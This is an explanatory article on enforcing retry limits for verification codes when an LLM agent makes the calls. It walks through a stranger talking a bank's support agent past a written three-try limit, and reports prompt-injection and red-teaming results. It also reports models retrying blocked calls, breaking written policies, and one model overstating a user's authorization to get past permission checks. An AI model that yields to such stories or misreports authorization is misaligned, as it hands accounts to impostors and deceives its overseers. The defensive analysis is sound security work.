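# Enforcing retry limits on sensitive actions taken by LLM agents

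## What a retry limit protects and what changes when a model makes the calls

A retry limit is a cap on how many times someone may submit a password, PIN or code before a system stops accepting more. Cash machines have one for card PINs, as do most login pages for passwords. These limits are needed because the secrets people can comfortably type are short. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so three guesses have a three-in-a-million chance of finding it, but someone who can keep guessing will eventually succeed. A much longer secret wouldn't need a limit, but it would be tedious to read off a phone and type in. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the rules that US federal agencies follow when they check identity online, requires a limit on failed attempts for any code of this kind shorter than 64 bits, which includes a six-digit code at about 20 bits.

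A *one-time code* is a random number that a company generates on the spot, sends to a phone or address it already has on file, and accepts once. Whoever types it back has shown that they can read messages sent there. Under the NIST rules, the code has at least six digits and the customer has ten minutes to use it. Asking for a new code must not reset the count of failures, because the limit would then apply to each code separately and the total number of guesses would be unlimited.

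*Throttling* slows or caps attempts over time. *Lockout* is harsher because the system refuses all further attempts until time passes or someone restores access. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my login?*, repeatedly entering wrong codes at login can lock a ChatGPT account, and the user then has to wait or contact support. Both measures affect account owners who make mistakes as well as impostors, so companies rarely set the limit at one attempt.

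A *verification step* is a check where a person proves who they are, and each value submitted to it, right or wrong, is an *attempt*. The verification step protects a *sensitive action*, which is one that does harm if a company takes it for the wrong person, such as resetting a password. The harm can be widespread, as when thefts of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

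### The agent loop, and a bank's support agent

An LLM agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the actions the model requests. The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a request in a fixed format, the developer's code carries it out, and the result returns to the model as more text. This request, called a *tool call*, names a function and supplies its arguments.

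Consider a bank whose support agent works in a chat window. Its developers have given it three tools. The tool send_code texts a fresh six-digit code to the phone number on file. The tool check_code takes the digits that the customer typed and returns whether they match. The tool change_phone replaces the number on file, and it is the sensitive action of the three, because every later code will go to the new number. The bank has a rule, "three tries", after which nobody may change the number through the chat. When a customer writes that they have a new phone number and still have the old phone to hand, the loop runs like this:

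1. The bank's software sends the model the bank's written instructions, a description of the three tools, and the customer's message.
2. The model replies with a tool call for send_code. So far nothing has happened outside the conversation.
3. The software reads the call, runs the function, and the text message goes out.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
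5. The model decides what comes next. Here it asks the customer for the code, and when the customer answers, it calls check_code with the digits.
6. The result comes back as a match or a mismatch, and the model decides again. After a match it can call change_phone. After a mismatch it can ask the customer to look again, call check_code once more, apologise, or pass the case to a member of staff.

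In Anthropic's description, the loop repeats as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. Nothing in the loop counts wrong codes, so someone has to add a counter if the bank wants one.

On a login page, each press of the button sends one attempt to the server, but in the chat a model decides whether to submit anything, when, and with what value. If a customer writes that the code might be either of two numbers and the model tries both, one message has led to two attempts.

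The example resembles products already on sale. Sher's *Secure Data connectors with One-Time Passcode* describes how Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom, can email a six-digit code before it uses a connection to a company's own systems. The customer has three attempts to type the code into the conversation before the connection fails. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) shows a working support agent that asks for an emailed code before it changes a phone number and that resists basic guessing. The bank in the example sends its codes by text because NIST forbids sending them by email but allows text messages with extra conditions.

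### A new guess, a second call and a second delivery

People use the word "retry" for three different events, and a limit that treats them alike will be wrong about at least one.

Suppose the customer misreads the text message and types two digits in the wrong order. The tool returns a mismatch, so the customer looks again and sends another number. That is a new guess by a person, which is what the limit is meant to count. An honest customer needs room for one or two such guesses, and an impostor gets the same allowance because the bank can't tell from the digits which of them it is dealing with.

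A *model-requested retry* is a further attempt that occurs because the model decided to call the tool again, possibly without the customer knowing. For example, if a code begins with a zero and the model passes it as an ordinary number, the zero is lost and the tool returns an error. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will respond to an invalid call by trying again two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. This is helpful for a weather lookup that lacks the name of a city. With check_code, it could use up all three of the customer's tries on a single code that the customer typed correctly. One remedy is to check the format first and reject malformed values without comparing them to the real code, so that they don't use up a try or help anyone guess the code. Every value that is compared to the real code has to count as a try, whether the customer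 or the model decided to send it.

A *transport retry* repeats the same request because the network or a server failed, so it contains no new guess. Usually a library in the bank's software sends it without the model's involvement. After a time-out, the sender can't tell whether the original request was processed. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns developers who use the company's payment service that after a failed connection they may not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. This uncertainty can cause two problems for check_code. A library that re-sends a request up to three times, which is a common default, can turn one mistyped code into four recorded failures and lock the customer out. If the code was right, the first request may have used it up before the reply was lost. The second request then fails because the code is no longer valid, and the customer is told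 that it was wrong.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a repeat after a time-out as justified if there is proof that the original request ended without any effect and cannot take effect later, or if the service guarantees that repeating it will not act twice. Looking up whether the action happened gives weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original request may still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents that billed customers, sent email and published posts in simulated services. When the client software re-sent requests automatically, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its report is a poor way to detect duplicates.

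The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the service stores the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result for any later request with the same key. If the bank's check_code works this way, repeated deliveries of a wrong code all return the same "no match, two tries left", and the count falls only once. Each key must be tied to one code, because otherwise a new guess could pass as a re-send and escape the count. Li's simulated billing service rejects a used key that arrives with different contents, and check_code needs the same rule.

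Software should also choose the key. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a timed-out request and an invalid one, and varied only the description of the invalid key. When they called it an "alternative key string", the model repeated the request under the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they called it a "candidate recovery key", the model did so in 10. Two sister models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, so not every model has this weakness, but a bank can avoid relying on the model's choice. This matters most where the kinds of retry overlap, as when the model receives the time-out error and repeats the call itself. Li suggests that the surrounding software assign one key to each intended action and override any key the model supplies. For the bank, this would mean one key for each code the customer submits.

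### Where unwanted attempts come from

The most familiar source is a stranger in the chat who claims to be the customer. The stranger may guess, or may say that the text message arrived late or that a colleague at the bank has already promised them another try. A human clerk can fall for this too, but a model is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which is text from a user or a third party that the model wrongly treats as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes this weakness to the technology itself, because a language model inherently does not distinguish between instructions and data. It says that developers who label some text as "data" are adding that distinction to a system that lacks it. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer powers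 can manipulate into using its own.

The misleading text doesn't have to come from the person in the conversation. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "prompt injection" only for cases where a third party gets instructions into the material that the model reads. Support agents read a lot of material that third parties can influence. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe agents that process a shared inbox full of automated mail, and others whose reference library includes comments from a public forum. In the bank's case, a rule about suspicious customers would miss the attack if the customer is genuine but a document the agent opened for them contains the instruction to keep trying.

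*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured both routes on five fairly small Qwen models, using a benchmark built for attacks on agents. Direct injection succeeded in 57.9% of cases and indirect injection, through material the agent read, in 22.3%. With a software check on every tool call, the rates fell to 5.9% and 3.8%. These results somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because the check in that test let the agents read data but blocked nearly every change, including legitimate ones, and success on harmless tasks dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%. A bank that wants customers to be able to change their phone numbers needs a more selective check.

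An agent can also make unwanted attempts when nobody has misled it. For example, an agent told to solve a customer's problem may call a tool again after the tool refuses. In another part of the same study, Sankar and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark called τ²-bench and had their software refuse forbidden calls with a message saying only that the call had not run. One model, with two billion parameters, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or nearly two per action. When the refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Larger models may repeat calls less, although Anthropic documents a milder version of this behaviour in Claude after an invalid call.

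When the server receives a call to check_code with six digits in it, it can't tell whether the call came from a forgetful customer, a thief, a planted sentence or the model retrying on its own. The retry count therefore has to include every such call.

### The instructions or the software

The bank can set its limit of three tries at the code in two ways. It can write in the agent's instructions that the model should allow three tries and then stop. This is an *instructed limit*, which exists only as text the model is told to follow. Or it can have check_code, or another program outside the model, count the tries and refuse the fourth whatever the model asks for. This is an *enforced limit*. An instructed limit takes a minute to write and needs no change to the bank's systems, but it may not be enough.

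Vendors have tended to move at least the verification step outside the model. In ServiceNow's *Email One-time passwords (OTP) authentication*, the caller gives the code to an AI voice agent, but the platform validates it. Ozil (2025), in *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification*, describes a Salesforce agent with one action that emails a code and another that checks it. A successful check sets a variable named "Verified", and a filter on that variable controls whether the agent can reach the actions that manage a customer's bookings. The filter does not limit how many wrong codes someone may submit, and Ozil's walk-through does not cover such a limit.

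Developers also build this arrangement themselves. *Fin + Data Connectors* (בן גטניו, 2026), a question on Intercom's user forum, described a pair of tools much like send_code and check_code. One generated a code and the other verified it, and Fin was supposed to call them in that order before it fetched personal data. The setup was not working well, and Intercom's staff recommended the product's built-in check instead wherever an emailed code would be enough.

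Rules that are written down but not enforced by software are still easy to find. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that in the airline part of τ²-bench, the agent's policy document states twice that the booking software does not check the airline's cancellation rules. If the model submits a cancellation that the rules forbid, the software carries it out. If a bank builds check_code the same way, the tool will compare every code the model submits, even after the retry limit has been reached.

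## Why a limit written in the instructions does not hold

The bank could instruct the model in one line to allow three tries at the code and, after the third wrong one, tell the customer that the chat can't change the number. A good model will follow that instruction most of the time. But a security limit also has to hold when somebody is trying to get past it, and the way language models work makes that hard to achieve with text alone.

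### A transcript instead of a counter

An ordinary program limits tries by storing a count of wrong codes and checking it before accepting another code. A language model stores nothing between replies, so it has to work out the count from the conversation each time. It must find the earlier calls to check_code, decide which were tries and add them up, while also replying to the customer's last message.

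The model can count only the attempts that appear in the text it receives. Models accept a limited amount of text, and long conversations cost more to process, so the surrounding software often drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. A summary might accurately record that the customer had trouble with the code and that the bank sent a new one, but leave out the number of attempts, which the rule depends on. A new chat window starts with an empty transcript, so the model can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a stranger three more tries.

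Even with a complete transcript, the agent may not give the rule its proper weight. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, suggest that in long conversations an agent may lose focus on the policy it received at the start and favour what the user said recently. In the bank's chat, the agent might therefore give more weight to the customer's latest excuse than to the rule about three tries, which came at the start.

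Models also tend to call a tool again after a failure that looks fixable, as Claude does when it corrects and repeats invalid calls. Sometimes they repeat calls even after a flat refusal. In *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an email tool and had separate software block messages that would leak secret files. In one configuration the agent called the tool eight times and the software blocked every call. They attributed the longer running time to the agent's repeats after each refusal. If the ban had existed only in the instructions, nothing would have stopped the first email.

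### How a fourth try happens

Suppose a stranger has opened a chat in a customer's name, and the bank's limit exists only in the instructions. The model sends a code to the customer's phone, which the stranger doesn't have. The stranger guesses three codes, and check_code returns a mismatch each time. The model counts the attempts correctly and writes that it can't change the phone number in this chat.

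The stranger replies that the third number was a typing mistake. Honest customers write the same thing every day. The instruction doesn't define a try, so the model has to decide whether a typing mistake counts as one, and it can finish the task only if the mistake doesn't count. It calls check_code again. The tool keeps no count of tries, so it compares the fourth value with the real code just as it compared the first.

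The transcript now contains a fourth try that went ahead, which makes a fifth look less unusual. The stranger says that the text message has only just arrived and that the earlier numbers came from an old one. The model sends a new code. Under the NIST rules this must not reset the count, but the bank's one-line instruction doesn't cover new codes. After another mismatch, the stranger says a supervisor at the branch approved one more try, which the model has no tool to check. By now the conversation is long, so the software replaces its first half with a summary. The model finds only one recent mismatch in what remains, so it follows its instructions and offers two more tries.

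The model never had to reject the rule, only to interpret it several times using facts supplied by the stranger, who had an interest in the outcome. If the model had refused at any point, the stranger could have closed the window and started again. A counter inside check_code would have blocked the fourth call and every later one, because its result doesn't depend on the reason for the call.

The bank's design may have a larger flaw than the missing counter. If change_phone runs whenever the model calls it, the requirement for a correct code also exists only in the instructions. The story about the supervisor could then lead the model to skip the code and change the number.

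### What happens to written rules in airline bookings

No published experiment tests a three-try limit in exactly this form. The nearest evidence comes from tests such as the airline part of τ²-bench, where agents receive a company's rules in writing and use tools that don't check whether they follow them.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, on all 50 airline tasks, five times each. Another model played the customer, and the benchmark compared the final state of the booking database with the correct one. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6%. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. Breaking a rule that the tool doesn't check has this result, though other mistakes can cause it too. The call goes through and the agent may report success, so an operator who reads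 the transcript sees nothing wrong.

Reddy and colleagues then placed four small programs, which they call gates, in front of the booking software. Each gate reads the proposed tool call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One blocks cancellations that break the airline's rules on fares, timing, insurance and flown segments. The others cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second round with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

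The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success went from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five runs from 8% to 26%. An agent that gets a task right once may therefore get it wrong the next time, so a stranger who can keep testing a limit may eventually get past it.

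One task involved a customer who gave false information to obtain a cancellation. With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 runs of each configuration. Without them, no configuration succeeded in more than one of 16 runs. The cancellation gate used the booking record rather than the customer's account of it. A retry counter likewise uses the recorded number of attempts, even if someone claims that the third one didn't count.

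When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-5.2, a stronger model, the gates made a smaller difference but still raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6%. They ran this comparison only once, with five runs per task, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gates rejected at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, but they suggest that even a much better model, given the full policy, still requested forbidden changes.

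The gates varied in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked every rejection against the benchmark's correct sequence of actions, and included a fifth gate in this check that they had left out of the main set.

| Gate | Calls rejected | Correctly rejected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
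| Basic economy (not in the main set) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate mostly obstructed legitimate requests. Software applies a badly encoded rule as reliably as a good one, so if a rule is moved out of the instructions, somebody has to encode it correctly and check the result. A cap of three is easier to encode than a baggage policy because the program only compares two numbers, although deciding what to count takes more thought.

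The retail part of τ²-bench served as a control. Its tools already enforce many of the shop's rules, so a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, successful runs went from 40 of 64 to 37. The difference is small enough to be chance, and they trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries the tools would have accepted. The benefit in the airline tasks therefore came from adding enforcement that was missing, and duplicating an existing check adds little except another place for bugs. If the bank's check_code already counts failures and refuses a fourth attempt, it doesn't need a gate to repeat the count.

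Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether more forceful wording of the same rules would have produced the same gain. They argue that wording can't help with the false story, where the model knows the rule but has the facts wrong, but it might help elsewhere. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy, but both rounds of tests used the same 50 tasks, so the size of the gain on new tasks is unclear. The reason given with each rejection may also have helped the agent find a permitted way to proceed.

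Counting individual calls shows the weakness of written rules more clearly than counting completed tasks. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, examined each call with which an agent tried to change something in τ²-bench. The agent, a 26-billion-parameter model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, had the policy in its instructions. It broke a written rule in 234 of its 353 calls (66.3%) in the airline tasks and 188 of 611 (30.8%) in the retail tasks. The airline figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule that the customer must confirm each change. With a gate, the shares fell to 2.6% in the airline tasks and 6.9% in the retail tasks. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the small model in the airline tasks, breaking the rules in 86.9% of its calls.

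### Customers who push

The simulated customer cooperates in most benchmark tasks, but a thief looks for wording that gets the model to break the rules. Palumbo and colleagues chose six τ²-bench tasks that tend to provoke violations, three airline and three retail, and tested three of the strongest models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model attempted each task five times with the policy in its instructions, and five times with no written policy but with software that blocked forbidden calls and explained why. The models succeeded in 48% of the 90 runs with the written policy and in 93% of the 90 runs with the blocking software.

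In two of the six tasks, the customer behaves much like the stranger in the bank's chat. One customer wants to cancel a flight booked by accident, which the airline doesn't accept as a reason, and then describes the same situation as a change of plans. The other keeps asking for an exception. With written rules, the three models together passed 2 of 30 runs on these tasks, and with enforcement they passed all 30. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the models treated the reworded reason as a new one that might be valid. The bank's model would face the same difficulty when the stranger blames a wrong code first on a typing mistake and then on a late message.

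A model can break the policy even without pressure. In a booking task from the same set, Claude added checked baggage in four of five runs although the customer had declined it. Enforcement also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.2 accounted for all six failures in the enforced runs, none of which broke the policy. They were mistakes such as leaving out a passenger.

The jump from 48% to 93% describes hard cases. Palumbo and colleagues later ran all 164 airline and retail tasks, keeping the written policy in place both with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. With an ordinary mix of customers, enforcement therefore adds a few points to what the written rules already achieve. It makes a much larger difference when a customer pushes for something the agent is likely to wrongly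 allow, and an impostor can do that every time.

A claim of permission can also lead an agent to break its instructions. In a separate test by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had explicit instructions not to leak confidential files. It opened a document containing a false notice that senior management had approved sending such files to an outside auditor, and it sent them in all five runs. GPT-4.1-mini is a small and fairly old model, but the false notice closely resembles the case of the supervisor at the branch.

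For this purpose, Nakash and colleagues automated *red-teaming*, the practice of deliberately attacking one's own system. Their attacker was a set of language models that studied the airline's policy, planned a false but plausible account of the situation and then talked to the agent. It made 20 requests that the policy forbids, each in four separate conversations. Against an agent running on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 70% of conversations, and at least once in four tries for 85% of the requests. A simulated customer who made the same requests without a plan succeeded in 42.5% of conversations, and at least once in four tries for 60% of the requests. A customer who merely insisted did slightly better, with 47.5% and 65%.

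The retail experiment by Nakash and colleagues comes closest to the bank's situation. They added one rule, that the agent must authenticate the user before any sensitive action on an account, and counted how often the opponent got an action without authentication. With GPT-4o, the opponent succeeded in 2.5% of single conversations, and in at least one of four conversations for 6.7% of tasks. Qwen2.5 70B failed far more often, at 31.7% and 46.7%. The agents followed this short, clear rule much more reliably than the airline's complicated ones, but GPT-4o's failure rate still more than doubled when the opponent had four conversations instead of one.

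Nakash and colleagues also tested better wording, which Reddy and colleagues had not. Telling the agents that the policy outranked anything a user wrote, and marking it off with special tags, helped little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped more, and repeating only the relevant parts helped most. But under the planned attack, the benefit shrank as the number of conversations per request grew. With four, the opponent's success rate averaged over 80% across five models, even against the best of these defences.

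The agents in this study ran on models from 2024. The opponent had the full policy document, which a stranger might have to piece together from the agent's refusals, but unlike a person, it didn't learn from one conversation to the next.

### Many conversations, one breach

Four conversations are very few. A bank's chat is open all day, and a thief can use it for weeks. Let *q* be the chance that the rule gives way in one conversation, so that it holds with a chance of 1 − *q*. If the conversations don't influence one another, the chance that the rule holds in all *n* of them is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

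1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that the model never breaks the rule is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 95%, even though the model follows the rule 99 times out of 100.

| Chance of a breach in one conversation | Conversations for an even chance of a breach | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
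| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If the model becomes ten times more reliable, the thief needs about ten times as many conversations. That helps, but the thief will still succeed eventually as long as the chance of success in each conversation, *q*, is above zero and nothing limits the number of conversations, *n*.

The formula assumes that *q* is the same in every conversation and that the outcomes are independent, and neither is quite true. Suppose that half of all stories never work on the model and the other half work 2% of the time, so the average is still 1%. A thief who picks one story at random and repeats it 300 times has only about a 50% chance of success, because there is a 50% chance that the story never works. A thief who uses both kinds equally has about a 95% chance, the same as the formula gives. The formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who repeats one failing approach,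 but it is about right for someone who varies it.

Published results show this pattern. AI companies release a *system card*, a report on safety tests, with each new model, and some cards now include attack success rates by number of tries. The middle column below lists figures from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The right-hand column lists the formula's predictions based on the first of those figures.

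| Tries | Reported success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close at ten tries and much too high at a hundred, as one would expect if some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200, where the formula would predict nearly 100%. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-try rate to 57.1%. Retries therefore help attackers less than the formula predicts, but they still made success more likely than not.

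Learning has the opposite effect, because a thief who notices that the model hesitated over the late text message will begin the next conversation there, so *q* rises with experience. Thieves can also share what they learn. For the bank, *n* counts everyone's attempts, so it grows even if each thief gives up after an afternoon.

How much harm a breach can do depends on the tools. If it only allows extra guesses at a six-digit code, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, so ten more usually won't open an account. A model that obeys the limit may even allow more guesses overall. With three tries per conversation and a fresh start each time, 300 conversations allow 900 guesses without breaking the rule. At *q* = 1%, the same 300 conversations would produce about three breaches, and each would have to allow about 300 extra guesses to match that total. But if change_phone works without a correct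 code, one breach is enough to hand over the account. The bank should therefore use software to enforce the count of failures and to block change_phone until a code matches.

### What better models and better instructions can do

The case for relying on instructions has grown stronger. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 tests of Claude Opus 5 operating a web browser. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The setting also matters. Attacks often succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, but all 200 tries failed in a restricted coding environment.

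Instructions also improve ordinary behaviour and are easy to add. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the Claude app's safety instructions than without them. An instruction to allow only three tries would probably have a similar effect in the bank's chat. Most customers would never notice that the limit came from an instruction, because they would enter the right code or accept a polite refusal.

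Part of this evidence doesn't apply to the bank. The browser tests and Gray Swan's measure cover indirect prompt injection, which comes through material that the model reads. The stranger in the chat is the person the model is supposed to help, and the story about the supervisor contains no hidden instructions, only a claim that might be true. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two Anthropic models newer than Opus 5, reports that resistance to indirect injection had improved again, but that accepting unverifiable claims of authorization is a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. It also reports that the model sometimes got around broken permission checks to finish a task, including by overstating what the user had authorized. A bank whose software relies on the model's statement that a customer has passed the check, or that a supervisor has agreed, would be exposed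 to both problems.

The low success rates offer less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an attacker given 15 independent tries succeeds 2.0% of the time, each try has about a 0.13% chance of success, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 2,200 tries. A program can make that many far more easily than a person typing by hand. The true number could be far higher if most approaches never work, or lower if the attacker learns from failed tries. The absence of failures in the 129 browser tests doesn't rule out a 1% failure rate, because a model with that rate would pass all 129 about a quarter of the time.

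If check_code has a working counter that carries over between conversations, a fourth guess is never checked against the real code in any conversation. This holds for every version of the model, so the bank doesn't have to measure *q* again after each upgrade. The check also adds little delay. In Palumbo and colleagues' later tests on τ²-bench, the median time to approve or block a call was under a millisecond.

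The limit should stay in the instructions so that the model can tell the customer how many tries remain, ask them to reread the message before the last one, and stop submitting codes when the tool refuses. If the model fails to follow that line, or a stranger persuades it to ignore the limit, the bank's customers may get a confusing answer, but the stranger gets no extra guess because the tool enforces the limit.

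## Choosing how many attempts to allow

Once software counts the attempts, the bank has to choose a limit. The familiar limit of three tries could mean three in a row, three a day or three for each code, and these give a thief very different chances over a year. The right setting depends on how likely a guess is to succeed and how often honest customers get a code wrong.

### The chance of a lucky guess

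Suppose a code is equally likely to be any of *N* values, and someone makes *k* different guesses at it. The chance that one of them is right is

*k* / *N*

Three guesses at a random six-digit code have a three in a million chance, or 0.0003%, of including the right one. If the code never changes, each wrong guess rules out one value, so a million different guesses are certain to include it.

If the bank replaces the code after every guess, a wrong guess rules out nothing. The chance of at least one success in *n* guesses then follows the same formula as breaches over many conversations, with 1/*N* in place of *q*:

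1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*n*

| Guesses at a six-digit code | Same code throughout | New code for every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |

Sending fresh codes barely lowers the thief's chance of success until the thief has made tens of thousands of guesses, and even after a million guesses the chance is still 63%. The bank's chat falls between the two columns because it allows a few guesses at each code before sending another. For any realistic number of guesses, the thief's chance is close to the total number of guesses divided by a million, however the guesses are spread over codes.

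Longer codes help much more than stricter limits. Each extra digit divides the thief's chance by ten, whereas cutting the limit from ten tries to three divides it by a little over three. Ten tries at an eight-digit code give the thief a one in ten million chance, which is 30 times lower than with three tries at a six-digit code, and they leave the customer more room for mistakes. The drawback is that the customer has a longer number to copy and will probably make a few more mistakes.

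Asking for two secrets can also make guessing harder, but only if the reply doesn't reveal which one was wrong. A four-digit PIN and a six-digit code have ten billion possible combinations. If the reply reveals that the PIN was right and the code wrong, a thief can find the PIN first and then the code, which takes at most 1,010,000 guesses if neither changes. For payment services in the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) forbids replies that identify the incorrect element. An agent's tool should likewise return one result for the whole check, because the model may tell the user which secret was wrong if the tool's output identifies it.

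### Secrets that people choose or strangers can look up

The formula *k*/*N* works for codes that a computer picks at random, but people don't pick PINs at random. Joseph Bonneau, a security researcher, measures the strength of such secrets by the share that a well-informed guesser finds within a fixed number of guesses. List the possible values from the most to the least common, and call their shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. A guesser who works down the list has a chance of success within *k* guesses of

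λ(*k*) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

If all *N* values are equally common, the chance that one of *k* different guesses is correct is *k*/*N*. If a few values are very popular and are guessed first, the early guesses are far more likely to be correct than the later ones.

Some four-digit sequences are much more common than others in passwords leaked from the website RockYou. In *The security of customer-chosen banking PINs* (2012), Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson found that 1234 was the most common, with 66,193 occurrences, followed by 2007 with 39,557 and then 2006. The accompanying paper, *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, combined data of this kind with a survey of over 1,100 bank customers to give the first published estimates of how hard customer-chosen bank PINs are to guess.

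Most of these customers had a PIN that was close to random, often because they had kept the one they were given. But Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren't that hard to guess* reports that 23% had chosen a date, and nearly a third of those had used their own birthday. Over 99% of customers carried their birth date in the same wallet or purse as their cards. A thief who reads the date and guesses in the best order succeeds with about one in 11 wallets. If the bank refuses PINs such as 1111 and 1234, the success rate falls to one in 18. With a random four-digit PIN, even ten guesses would succeed with only one wallet in a thousand.

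Extra digits add less protection when people choose their own PINs. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) collected 1,220 four- and six-digit PINs by asking people to choose one for unlocking a phone. Against an attacker with 10, 30 or 100 guesses, the six-digit PINs were little or no safer than the four-digit ones. Adam Aviv, one of the researchers, explains in George Washington University's *Personal Identification Numbers* that the most popular six-digit PINs are even more predictable than the most popular four-digit ones. The researchers recommend blocking about 10% of possible PINs, which for four digits means the thousand most common. Bailey and colleagues (2023) later found that novices guess PINs about as well overall as attackers who work from large collections of real ones. The novices guessed fewer six-digit PINs than four-digit ones, so the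 extra digits may stop some casual thieves.

Support agents often ask for a postcode, a birth date or the last four digits of a US social security number. A retry limit doesn't stop someone who has looked up the answer, because their first guess is right. Someone who knows only the year of a customer's birth has 365 dates to choose from, so three guesses succeed 0.8% of the time, nearly 3,000 times as often as three guesses at a texted code. The bank can use such details to find the right account, but it shouldn't accept them as proof of who is asking. Companies that still rely on security questions should at least limit how many answers a person can try. OWASP's *WSTG*, a testing guide from a software security non-profit, lists these questions among the places where testers should look for a lockout.

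### Limits that reset and limits that don't

A *consecutive limit* caps the number of failures in a row, and the count resets to zero after a success. A *windowed limit* caps the number of failures within a period, such as the last 24 hours. Either can look strict and still allow thousands of guesses over a year.

Suppose the bank allows three tries at each code and five codes a day. That is 15 guesses a day, or 5,475 a year, which gives a stranger a 0.55% chance of getting into a particular account. The owner would receive 1,825 unexpected text messages and would probably complain long before the year ended, but the limit would never stop the stranger. If the chat asked for the last four digits of a social security number under the same limits, the stranger would have a 55% chance, because those digits have only 10,000 possible values and don't change, so each wrong guess rules one out.

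A consecutive limit has a different weakness, because the count of a stranger's wrong guesses resets whenever the account's owner logs in. NIST allows up to 100 failures in a row and recommends that a successful login clear the earlier failures. Suppose the owner logs in every morning with a texted code, and a stranger makes 99 wrong guesses between one login and the next, so the count never reaches 100. Over a year the stranger makes 36,135 guesses and has about a 3.5% chance of success. The stranger gets more guesses if the owner logs in more often. With a limit of three, the stranger can make only two guesses between logins, or 730 a year, and has a 0.07% chance of success.

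NIST narrows this gap by clearing only the failures for the method that the owner has just used. For example, logging in with a fingerprint doesn't clear the failures for texted codes. Software that keeps a single count for the whole account lacks this protection.

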